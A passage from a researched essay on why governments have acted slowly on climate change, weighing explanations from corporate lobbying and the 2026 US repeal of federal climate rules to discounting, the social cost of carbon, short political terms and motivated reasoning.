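Some opponents tried to persuade the public that the science was unsettled. Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, is the best-documented case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared what the company's scientists had predicted with what later happened.

"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections of future temperature, made between 1977 and 2003. It counted a projection as accurate if it matched the observed warming within the margin of uncertainty. On the simplest test, 10 of the 16 were accurate, or 63%. The share rose to 75% when the test allowed for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels. Grouping related projections gave results as high as 83%. On average, the company's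 scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched academic and government projections within the uncertainty. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions.

The study is strong evidence that Exxon's public doubts did not reflect what its own scientists had found, but weaker evidence that the company hid something governments needed to know. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers, often with academic co-authors, and government scientists had equally good projections of their own. Supran and colleagues also did not measure whether Exxon's statements changed public opinion or policy.

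Doubt can delay policy by reducing awareness, and this may partly explain why only about half of Americans name human activity as the main cause of warming. But a company can lobby against a policy without disputing any of the science. In 2013 the German government, which fully accepted that people were warming the planet, pressed the rest of the EU to weaken a proposed carbon limit for new cars after German carmakers objected to it. The EU put off full compliance by a year, to 2021. Better public understanding of the climate would have done little to prevent this, because the argument was about who should bear the cost and how soon.

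### What the lobbyists spent and what it achieved

In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched US federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade". He estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most ($554 million), followed by fossil fuel companies ($370 million) and the transport industry ($252 million). These three sectors and the main business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

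Spending rose and fell with the threat of legislation. It grew from $58 million in the 2003–04 Congress to $716 million in 2009–10, when Democrats controlled both houses and the presidency and meant to pass a climate law. By 2015–16 it had fallen to $154 million.

Brulle counted what each sector spent, not which side it took, so the ten-to-one ratio does not compare opponents with supporters, although people often quote it as if it did. He warns that sectors were divided. For example, utilities that burned mostly gas lobbied for the 2009 climate bill, while those that burned mostly coal lobbied against it.

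*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024), a working paper since extended to cover 2001–2025, estimates how much companies spend lobbying for and against climate policy. Companies don't have to disclose whether they support a bill, so the researchers looked at which party a firm's executives and lobbyists gave money to. They classed a firm's lobbying as anti-climate if these people gave mostly to Republicans and pro-climate if they gave mostly to Democrats. Among US-listed companies that lobbied on climate, average spending was $267,000 a year against policy and $195,000 a year in favour, a far smaller advantage than ten to one. The method must misclassify some firms, although the results broadly agreed with independent ratings of companies' positions.

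Leippold and colleagues also found that, as Olson's theory predicts, opposition was concentrated in oil and gas companies and utilities, while support was spread across many industries. Oil and gas companies spent about $262 million opposing climate policy over the period, and utilities spent about $251 million.

None of these totals shows that lobbying changed a decision. The best attempt to measure its effect concerns the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped most US emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The House of Representatives passed it, but Senate Democrats gave up on it in the summer of 2010, a handful of votes short. Companies had spent more than $700 million lobbying on it.

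The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill without relying on what the companies said. Meng describes the method in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. In 2009 and 2010 people could bet on whether the United States would adopt such a law, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of its chances. Meng and Rode checked whether each company's share price tended to rise or fall when those chances improved. If it fell, investors expected the company to lose from the bill. They then compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying.

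Companies with more at stake spent more, whether they expected to win or lose. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode worked, reports that the expected winners outspent the expected losers. But the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model of the contest to calculate that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. They estimated that this drop amounted to $60 billion in expected climate damage.

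This result fits poorly with the simple account of organised losers and scattered winners, because the corporate winners were organised and spent more. It still supports the broader claim that opponents had the advantage, since they only had to block legislation and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Brulle cites a study of 98 policy issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found a strong bias towards the status quo but few consistent effects of money. If the same is true here, the American system's bias against change helped opponents more than their wealth did.

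The 13-point figure depends on a single betting market and on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe how the Senate would have acted without lobbyists. Even without lobbying, the bill would have had only an estimated 55% chance of passing, so lobbying leaves much of its defeat unexplained. Meng lists other common explanations, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which left Democrats without the votes to overcome delaying tactics, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

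### The repeal of US federal climate rules

Because Waxman-Markey failed, US limits on greenhouse gases have rested mainly on an older law, the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its *endangerment finding*, a formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding gave the agency the legal basis to regulate them.

The Trump administration has now removed most of what followed. In 2025 Congress struck down a rule that charged oil and gas companies for wasted methane, and the EPA relaxed deadlines for other methane rules, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 14 September the EPA repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants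 and proposed to drop the remaining ones.

The EPA's first draft of the February rule attacked the science, using a report by five contrarian scientists chosen by the energy secretary. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine replied that the evidence of harm had become stronger since 2009, and a federal court found that the government had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, report that the final rule dropped the scientific argument altogether. Although the defenders of the science had won that argument, the EPA still repealed the rules, arguing instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that regulating US vehicles would be futile because they produce too little of the world's emissions to matter. The second argument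 uses the logic of free-riding as a legal reason not to act.

The courts may still restore them. The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. According to Harvard EELP, a law programme that tracks the case, two dozen states, health and environmental groups, and a trade association for electric vehicles have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court had set no timetable for the main arguments by mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a climate-sceptic blog. Opponents have also challenged the power-plant repeal, and the court had not ruled on that challenge by 8 October. Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission*, expect the dispute over the finding to reach the Supreme Court. If the justices fully accepted the EPA's reading, future administrations could not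 use this part of the Clean Air Act to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles, and probably could not use similar powers over other sources.

The pressure for the repeal came more from the administration itself and conservative policy groups than from industry. Project 2025, a plan for a new Republican administration organised by the Heritage Foundation, had called for the EPA to revisit the finding. Jenks and Dewey call the repeal "largely unwanted by industry", and some industries had warned against going so far. Companies that wanted looser standards had reasons to keep some federal regulation, because without it they could face stricter state rules and more lawsuits over climate damage.

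The EPA's analysis doesn't show a clear economic gain either. Its main estimate was that the February repeal would save $1.3 trillion by 2055, mainly through cheaper vehicles, but would cost almost $1.5 trillion, mainly through higher spending on fuel and maintenance. The cost estimate excludes any damage to health or the climate. When the EPA assumed lower fuel prices, it estimated a net saving of $250 billion.

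So the repeal fits poorly with the theory that companies simply get the policies they pay for. A defender could reply that fossil fuel companies spent decades funding campaigns against climate policy and helped create a political movement that no longer needs their encouragement. This is plausible but hard to test, and if it is true, buying out or weakening the companies now would not end the opposition.

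### Slow countries without oil or coal

Many countries with few fossil fuel companies have not acted much faster on climate change than others, as they should have if those companies were the main obstacle. Japan imports nearly all its fossil fuel, yet for years its national carbon tax was only about $2–3 a tonne. Ireland, which has no significant oil or coal industry, missed its 2020 EU emissions target by a wide margin. Britain had large coal, oil and gas industries but has cut its emissions to about half their 1990 level.

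Defenders of the explanation reply that the relevant industries include those that use fossil fuels or emit other greenhouse gases. Japan has powerful steelmakers and utilities, and Ireland has a large, well-organised cattle industry, which Colgan and colleagues would count among the owners of assets that add to warming. In Britain, the coal industry had shrunk and the miners' union had lost its decisive strike in 1985, before climate policy began. These replies are reasonable, but almost every country has some industry that emits a lot, so the theory needs a measure of opponents' strength that doesn't depend on how slow the policy turned out to be. Aklin and Mildenberger have tried to test the theory more systematically against the free-riding explanation.

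Corporate support for climate policy raises a similar difficulty. Leippold and colleagues found that utilities, the second-largest spenders against climate policy, were also the largest spenders in favour of it, and that those with a lot of nuclear power tended to support it. Some of this support may have been insincere. Brulle describes work by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, who found companies that belonged to both a coalition for climate legislation and another against it. Grumbach thought they preferred no law, but joined the supporters so that any law that did pass would be milder. They stopped lobbying for legislation once the threat of a law had gone. This explains some of the corporate support, but not that of companies whose share prices rose when Waxman-Markey looked likely to pass.

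If the obstacle is a small group that would lose from climate policy, a government could compensate them. Colgan and colleagues note that Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery. Meng and Rode think Waxman-Markey would have had a better chance of passing if its free permits had been better distributed among companies. The bill already included compensation of this kind, as it would have given away about 85% of the permits at first. This won over many utilities, but the bill did not pass the Senate, where members also worried about ordinary voters, who would receive no permits and might see their energy bills rise.

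## The discounting explanation

Even a single world government that no company lobbied might cut emissions slowly, because it would pay the costs now and see most of the benefits decades later. When economists compare a policy's costs and benefits, they give later benefits less weight, and how much less can decide whether the policy looks urgent or wasteful. Some people therefore blame slow climate policy on *discounting*. They use the word for the economists' calculation, voters' impatience, and politicians' interest in the next election, although each of these can occur without the others.

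### How the calculation works

At an interest rate of 3%, £100 today becomes £103 in a year, so £103 next year is worth £100 now. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) introduces discounting with this example. The *social discount rate* is the yearly rate at which an analysis reduces the weight of society's future costs and benefits.

A small difference in the discount rate has a large effect over a century. Suppose warming will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Preventing that damage is worth about $249 billion today at a rate of 1.4%, $138 billion at 2% and $5 billion at 5.5%. An economist who uses 5.5% would reject a $10 billion project that prevented all of the damage, while one who uses 1.4% would accept it even at $200 billion.

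To choose a rate, economists usually start from the *Ramsey rule*, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

- *r* is the social discount rate.
- *ρ* (rho) is the *pure rate of time preference*, the rate at which we give people's well-being less weight just because it comes later. If *ρ* is zero, a person alive in 2126 counts as much as a person alive today.
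- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- *η* (eta) describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

An extra dollar in the future may count for less because its owner lives later (*ρ*) or because its owner will be richer (*ηg*).

### Stern against Nordhaus

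Nicholas Stern's 2006 review used a *ρ* of 0.1%, an *η* of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Stern thought it wrong to give people less weight because of when they are born. He kept the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, a chance that adds up to almost 10% over a century. His review concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, forever, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%.

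Nordhaus at the time used a *ρ* of 1.5%, an *η* of 2 and growth of 2%, which gave a rate of 5.5%. He complained that Stern's result "arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting", as *Debating Climate Economics* quotes him. Nordhaus chooses his numbers so that his model reproduces the returns investors earn, because money spent on climate policy could have been invested in something else. At 5.5%, $10 billion grows to about $2.1 trillion in a century, so our descendants would prefer that we invest the $10 billion than spend it to spare them $1 trillion of damage.

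This argument works only if somebody invests the money and keeps it invested for a hundred years. If a government decides against a carbon tax, taxpayers will spend most of the money they would have paid. Market returns also reflect what people alive today want for themselves, and people not yet born can't take part in the market. Nordhaus doesn't claim that his method settles what is fair. In the working-paper version of their latest model, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) wrote that the approach makes no case for the existing distribution of income over space or time.

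Stern's position is awkward too, because if future people count almost equally, we should save far more for them in every way than any society does. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that morality cannot demand such large sacrifices from one generation, and that people may reasonably give some priority to themselves and those close to them.

Disagreement about whether future generations count equally explains only about a third of the gap between 1.4% and 5.5%, though people often describe the whole dispute that way. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's *ρ* and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 4.1%, and preventing the trillion dollars of damage would have been worth $18 billion. Most of the gap comes from how rich Stern and Nordhaus expected our descendants to be, and how much they thought this should matter. On Nordhaus's numbers, people in a century will consume about seven times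 as much as we do, so climate policy takes money from poorer people today to benefit richer people later.

That is a serious argument, but anyone who makes it must also apply it to people alive today. With an *η* of 2, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a tenth of your income. Rich countries don't act as if they believed this. Using a single growth rate for the whole world also obscures the fact that much of the damage from warming will fall on people in poor countries, who may be no richer then than Europeans are today.

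Nordhaus has since lowered his rate a little. The 2023 working paper reduced *ρ* to 1%, mainly because market interest rates had fallen. In the published version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024), Barrage and Nordhaus reached a near-term rate of 4.5% that declines over time. They started from a 2% return on safe investments and added half of the extra 5% that investors demand for taking economy-wide risk.

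Barrage and Nordhaus added half the usual risk premium because they assumed that cutting emissions is about half as risky as an ordinary investment. If the economy booms, there will be more for warming to damage, so emissions cuts will pay off most when people are already rich, as shares do. But if cuts pay off most in a future that warming has impoverished, they are more like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for their figure is thin. The figure matters because without the adjustment their near-term discount rate would be 2%.

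### What other economists recommend

Stern and Nordhaus are both some way from the middle of their profession on discounting. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists who had published on discounting which long-term rate they would recommend. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. The working-paper version reports a sample of over 200 experts, a mean of 2.27% and a range from 0 to 10%.

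The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the same as Stern's. The median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, according to the passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). Most experts thought that both ethics and market behaviour should influence the rate, but on average they wanted ethics to count for more. Most also departed from the simple Ramsey rule in choosing their rate. The researchers asked about risk-free projects, so an economist could accept the 2% rate and still add something for risk, as Barrage and Nordhaus do.

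Hänsel and colleagues took the expert views they ran through Nordhaus's model from this survey, and most of those views favoured a target of 2°C or less. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later extended the comparison to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* and found common ground. So experts usually advise discounting the future at a modest rate. Governments that wanted a reason to wait could get one only from a minority of economists.

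### Uncertain rates and catastrophes

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, doubted Stern's very low discount rate but thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he argued that economists were much less sure which rate to use than their models implied.

Over long periods, this uncertainty favours a low rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 5.5%. We should average the value today of preventing the damage under each rate, rather than the rates themselves. That value is $249 billion at the low rate and $5 billion at the high rate, so the average is $127 billion. A single rate of about 2.1% would give the same result, compared with a midpoint of 3.45%. For damage 200 years away, the equivalent rate falls below 1.8%. At the high rate, preventing distant damage has almost no value today,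 so nearly all of the average comes from the low-rate case. Barrage and Nordhaus's rate declines over time partly because they allow for uncertainty about economic growth in a similar way.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the small chance of a catastrophe could matter more than the discount rate. If each disaster ten times worse than the last is only five times less likely, each step up the scale adds twice as much to the expected damage as the step before, and the total has no limit. Such a distribution has a *fat tail*. Weitzman thought our ignorance about extreme warming might produce one, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops giving an answer. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

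Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are strongly averse to risk. Weitzman later said that an infinite value was not believable as an empirical result. But even a moderately fat tail makes emissions cuts worth more as insurance, so a government could accept a fairly high discount rate and still have good reason to act early.

### The social cost of carbon

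Economists combine the discount rate with estimates of damage to calculate the social cost of carbon. They run a model of the economy and the climate with and without one extra tonne of emissions, add up the difference in damage over the following centuries, and discount it to the present. Barrage and Nordhaus show how much the answer depends on the rate:

| Constant discount rate | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2025 (2019 dollars) |
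|---|---|
| 5% | $37 |
| 4% | $58 |
| 3% | $102 |
| 2% | $207 |
| 1% | $571 |

With the declining discount rate that Barrage and Nordhaus prefer, the figure is $59 if governments follow the model's best path. They found that several leading models give similar results when they use the same discount rate. But the models can contain the same mistakes about damage. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that 3°C of warming would cost 3.1% of world output, and when they tried a published alternative of 9%, the figure rose from $59 to $146.

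*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) puts the damage much higher still, finding that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run. Most earlier studies compared hotter and cooler years within individual countries. This one uses natural swings in global temperature, because they track extreme weather much more closely than a single country's temperature does. The EDHEC Climate Institute places the result at the upper end of current estimates and reports that it implies a loss of 45% by 2100 with 3°C of warming.

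Bilal and Känzig put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne and concluded that a country as large as the United States would gain from cutting emissions alone. If they are right, free-riding is a mistake for the largest economies. In the ten-country example, if each tonne did $1,200 of damage, each country would save $120 for every $40 it spent. The estimate is not settled, partly because there is only one global temperature in any year, which makes it hard to separate its effect from everything else that moves the world economy. The estimate also depends heavily on the rest of the model. An earlier version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* put the loss at 12% per degree and the social cost at $1,367 a tonne. The loss per degree has since grown by more than half, but the cost per tonne has not grown with it.

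### The official American figure

US agencies began to use the social cost of carbon after a federal court ruling on fuel efficiency in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). They mostly used it to estimate the benefits of regulations. Each change of party in the White House since 2017 has changed the method:

| Estimate | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Whose damage it includes |
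|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2013 | $13, $46, $68 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | The whole world's |
| First Trump administration, 2019 | $1, $8 | 7%, 3% | The United States' only |
| Biden administration, 2023 | $120, $190, $340 | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | The whole world's |
| Second Trump administration, 2025 | None | – | – |

The 2013 values come from EPA's *Climate Change* page and the 2023 values from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. Both sets are for emissions in 2020. They are in different years' dollars, but inflation explains little of the change.

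Discounting explains only part of the change in the US government's estimates of the social cost of carbon. At a 3% discount rate, the estimate fell from $46 to $8 between 2013 and 2019, mostly because the Trump administration stopped counting damage in other countries, as a free-riding country would. At 2.5%, it rose from $68 to $120 between 2013 and 2023, largely because the EPA adopted newer estimates of the damage. The Biden administration also lowered the central rate to 2%, which most of the surveyed economists would accept.

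In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that had produced the government-wide estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Clark (2025) wrote that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Even where courts require an agency to count the tonnes, Clark told it not to put a price on them. The United States therefore no longer has a uniform official figure.

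No discount rate makes the damage exactly zero. Clark justified the change by listing eight kinds of uncertainty, starting with whether emissions are changing the climate at all and ending with the choice of discount rate. The lower estimates of 2017–2021 did help that administration justify weaker rules, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But the timing of the changes suggests that the administrations had largely decided what they wanted before they chose how to calculate the damage.

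### What governments charge and what the models recommend

Governments are doing much less than even economists with high discount rates advise, so a high discount rate does not explain the delay.

The average carbon price is now nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), but this average covers only the emissions that carry a price, just over 29% of the total. If the World Bank weighted each priced tonne equally, the average across all the world's emissions is about $6. Barrage and Nordhaus also arrived at $6 for 2022. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, found that less than a tenth of carbon dioxide emissions carry a price above $10 a tonne, and less than 0.5% a price above $100. Governments give many permits away, which is partly why they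 raised only $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, less than $2 for each tonne the world emitted.

Barrage and Nordhaus's best path requires a carbon price of $59 in 2025, about ten times the actual average. Even with a constant discount rate of 5%, the social cost of carbon in their model is $37, or six times that average. Inflation since 2019 makes the shortfall slightly larger. If the pattern in their results continues, discounting alone would lower the figure to $6 only at a rate of perhaps 10% or more, which almost nobody in the debate defends for damage a century away.

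Discounting may explain why an economist recommends a carbon price of $59 instead of $207, but not why governments charge $6. The gap between $59 and $6 is about the size that Nordhaus's free-riding model predicts, but organised opposition could produce one just as large.

Governments were not following economists' advice on carbon prices even when economists recommended much lower prices than they do now. A defender of the discounting explanation could reply that *A Question of Balance* (Nordhaus, 2008) proposed starting at about $7 a tonne of carbon dioxide and raising the price gradually, and that $7 is close to what the world charges now. But in 2010 only 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions carried any price, according to Ritchie and Rosado. The price on those emissions would have had to be about $100 a tonne to bring the average to $7, and it was a small fraction of that.

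Carbon prices also leave out regulations and subsidies. The UN Environment Programme expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, close to the 2.6°C on Barrage and Nordhaus's best path. This is weaker evidence than it seems that current policies are close to optimal, because Barrage and Nordhaus's model projects 3.6°C under those policies. If the UN agency's lower projection is right, one likely reason is that clean energy has become cheaper than the model assumes, which would also bring the best path below 2.6°C.

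In 2020 Germany's Federal Environment Agency, using low discount rates, put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €195, or €680 if future generations count equally. The following year Germany introduced a carbon price of €25 a tonne on heating and transport fuels. The agency only advises the government, and Germany also taxes fuel in other ways. Still, the great weight these officials gave to future generations did not lead to a carbon price that matched their estimates.

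Economists may have encouraged delay less directly, by making a slow start seem respectable in the 1990s and 2000s, when governments set the pattern for later policy. That influence is hard to measure, and it would have mattered most to officials who were looking for reasons to wait.

### Politicians' short terms

A politician can have a much higher discount rate than any economist recommends. If a leader faces an election every four years, has an even chance of losing each one, and cares only about what happens while in office, that leader in effect discounts the future at about 19% a year. Such a leader would value preventing $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now at about $30,000.

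Real politicians care about more than holding office, but the incentive is strong. Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks institutions do too little to counter it. His book *Long Problems* (2024), according to a review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, defines a long problem as one that lasts more than a human lifetime. Governments have to act on such problems well before they can see results, so action has certain costs and uncertain benefits, which helps opponents who would bear the costs. The people who would benefit most are not yet born and have no say. Institutions that suit the problem today may also not suit it in fifty years.

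Hale also expects the difficulty to grow, because as the damage gets worse, governments have to spend more time and money on floods and fires and have less left for preventing future ones. He proposes public bodies that would represent long-term interests and have some protection from short-term pressure, but acknowledges that they might misjudge the future or give it too much priority over the present.

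Politicians' short terms can't be the whole explanation either. China's leaders face no competitive elections, yet China's emissions grew faster than almost any other large country's for most of this century. Democracies also make some very long-term investments, including in railways, basic research and nuclear weapons. Some dangers from AI might arrive within a few years, which would put them partly within the terms of politicians now in office.

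### Do voters punish long-term investment?

Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential votes, county by county, with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. An elected government that follows these incentives will spend too little on prevention, even if voters would be better off with more.

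Voters who don't reward a policy don't necessarily punish it. Alberto Alesina, Dorian Carloni and Giampaolo Lecce studied rich democracies that had made large cuts to their budget deficits, which also require sacrifices now for benefits later. They found no evidence that voters systematically removed the governments responsible. Popular governments may be more willing to risk such cuts, so this doesn't show that the cuts were politically safe for every government.

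In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared a century of pension policy in Britain, Germany, the United States and Canada to understand why governments sometimes make such investments. He concluded that politicians invest in the future when they feel fairly safe from losing office over it, expect the policy to bring large long-term gains, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would pay for it. In the late 1990s, for example, Canada decided to raise pension contributions from less than 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% within a few years. The governing party won the next election with a larger majority. Most provinces had agreed to the change, which made it harder for anyone to campaign against it.

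Pensions are an easier case than climate policy because Canadians who paid more could expect a pension in return, while people who pay a carbon tax share the benefit with the whole world. Whether people accept such a tax once they see the bill is a separate question.

In a survey experiment by Jacobs and Matthews (2012), Americans supported a policy less when its benefits came later because they were less confident that the benefits would ever arrive. A later government might change the policy or spend the money on something else. Impatience explained little of the drop in support. Jacobs and Matthews later found that people were more willing to pay for long-term investments when they trusted the institution that would handle the money.

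This makes voters look more reasonable than the usual account of short-termism does. They have good reason to doubt that climate policy will last, since one US administration adopted standards meant to stay in place for decades and the next repealed them. If these voters already believe in the damage expected by 2100, telling them more about it would not help much. They would need some assurance that the policy they pay for will still exist.

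## The motivated-reasoning explanation

Free-riding, lobbying and short political terms could slow climate policy even if every voter understood the danger. Another explanation is that people may judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*, or may accept the conclusion and then avoid thinking about it. In either case, giving them more facts would achieve little. Researchers have proposed four main motives: people may want to agree with their friends, dislike the proposed remedies, want to believe that their society works well, or find the subject too upsetting to dwell on.

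### Agreeing with one's friends

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that US adults who knew more science or were better with numbers worried very slightly less about climate change. If people failed to take climate change seriously because they knew too little science, as is often claimed, those who knew more should have worried more. The researchers asked 1,540 adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They tested general science knowledge with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and skill with numbers with 14 word problems. The correlation with worry was −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

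People's values mattered far more. Respondents who accepted social hierarchy and disliked government interference rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 among those who favoured equality and collective action. Worry rose slightly with the combined science and numeracy score among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the two groups differed most among people with the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) later found a similar pattern in a national US survey, on climate change and other disputed subjects such as evolution.

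Kahan and colleagues attribute this to the social consequences of holding a belief. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the science a hoax. Neither can change the climate by being right. Each therefore does best to believe what their friends believe, and someone who is good at reasoning is better at finding arguments for it. This is another collective action problem, because a mistaken belief does almost no harm to the individual but great harm if millions of voters share it.

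The researchers called this interpretation provisional. The correlations are also tiny. In the hierarchical group, a correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for 1–2% of the variation in worry. The study gives good evidence that scientific knowledge doesn't close the gap between the camps, but weaker evidence that knowledge widens the gap.

### Disliking the remedy or defending the system

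The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay thought some people reject a problem because they dislike what governments would do about it. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their experiments. Participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then about a possible remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or another kind of regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% agreed. The type of remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

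Liberals behaved similarly when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment about violent break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen if the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

A difference of 33 percentage points is very large for such a small change in wording. But the three experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the climate result probably depends on a few dozen Republicans per version, and the true effect could be much smaller. Also, Republicans who doubted a rise of 3.2 degrees may have expected a smaller rise rather than none.

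Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith (2010) proposed a broader motive. People like to think that their society is fair and works well, and climate change suggests that its way of life is doing serious harm. In their surveys, people who defended the existing order more strongly were more likely to deny environmental problems, which partly explained why conservatives denied them more. The researchers then told some students that protecting the environment was patriotic and would preserve the American way of life. Strong defenders of the existing order became more willing to help the environment and to sign petitions.

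When other researchers later tested this kind of message on a US sample, it worked about as well on liberals as on conservatives. That is useful to campaigners, but it doesn't fit the theory well. If the message works by reassuring people who want to defend the system, it should have worked better on conservatives, who tend to want that more.

### Knowing about it but not thinking about it

The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied people who accepted the science. She spent a year in a Norwegian town of 14,000 people, which she called Bygdaby. The winter she was there, 2000–01, was unusually warm, and the first snow came about two months late. Newspapers linked the weather to global warming, but her book *Living in Denial* reports that residents did not write to the papers about it, press their politicians or burn less fuel.

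These were educated people who were politically active on other subjects. A review on Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, adds that rural Norwegians had seen little of the deliberate misinformation circulating in the United States. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, lists guilt, helplessness and fear of the future as the feelings that kept the subject out of conversation. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from her book, Norgaard describes a man who held his hands in front of his eyes and said, "People want to protect themselves a bit". She calls this *socially organised denial*, because the whole community helped to keep the subject at a distance. Norway also had a financial reason to avoid it, since much of the country's wealth comes from oil.

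Norgaard's account fits the survey findings of high concern and low priority better than the other three explanations do, but it is also the hardest to test, because a resident who does nothing may be avoiding a painful thought or may have reasonably decided that a letter to the local paper won't affect the climate. Norgaard did not compare Bygdaby with a town where people did act. Norway had also already had a carbon tax for about ten years, so its government had been able to act without much pressure from towns like Bygdaby.

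### Biased, or trusting different people?

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argued that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change has another explanation. People may be trying to get the answer right but trust different sources.

Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that people are the main cause of warming. A panel of scientists then reports that people are the main cause. Ann thinks the panel had a 90% chance of reporting this if it was true and a 10% chance if it was false, so under Bayes' rule her belief should rise to 90%. Bob thinks scientists win grants by sounding the alarm. He thinks the panel had a 90% chance of reporting this if it was true and an 80% chance if it was false, so his belief should rise only to 53%. If a radio host whom Bob trusts as much as Ann trusts scientists then says the opposite, Bob's belief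 should fall to 11%.

Bob is wrong about scientists, but he isn't defending his identity or excusing his behaviour. If people who know more science also follow the news more closely, they will hear more from the sources they trust, so the views of Ann's friends and Bob's friends could diverge as they learn more. This would produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues observed. The two accounts call for different remedies. A scientist or politician whom Bob trusts could change his mind if trust is the obstacle, but would find it harder if Bob stood to lose his friends by changing it.

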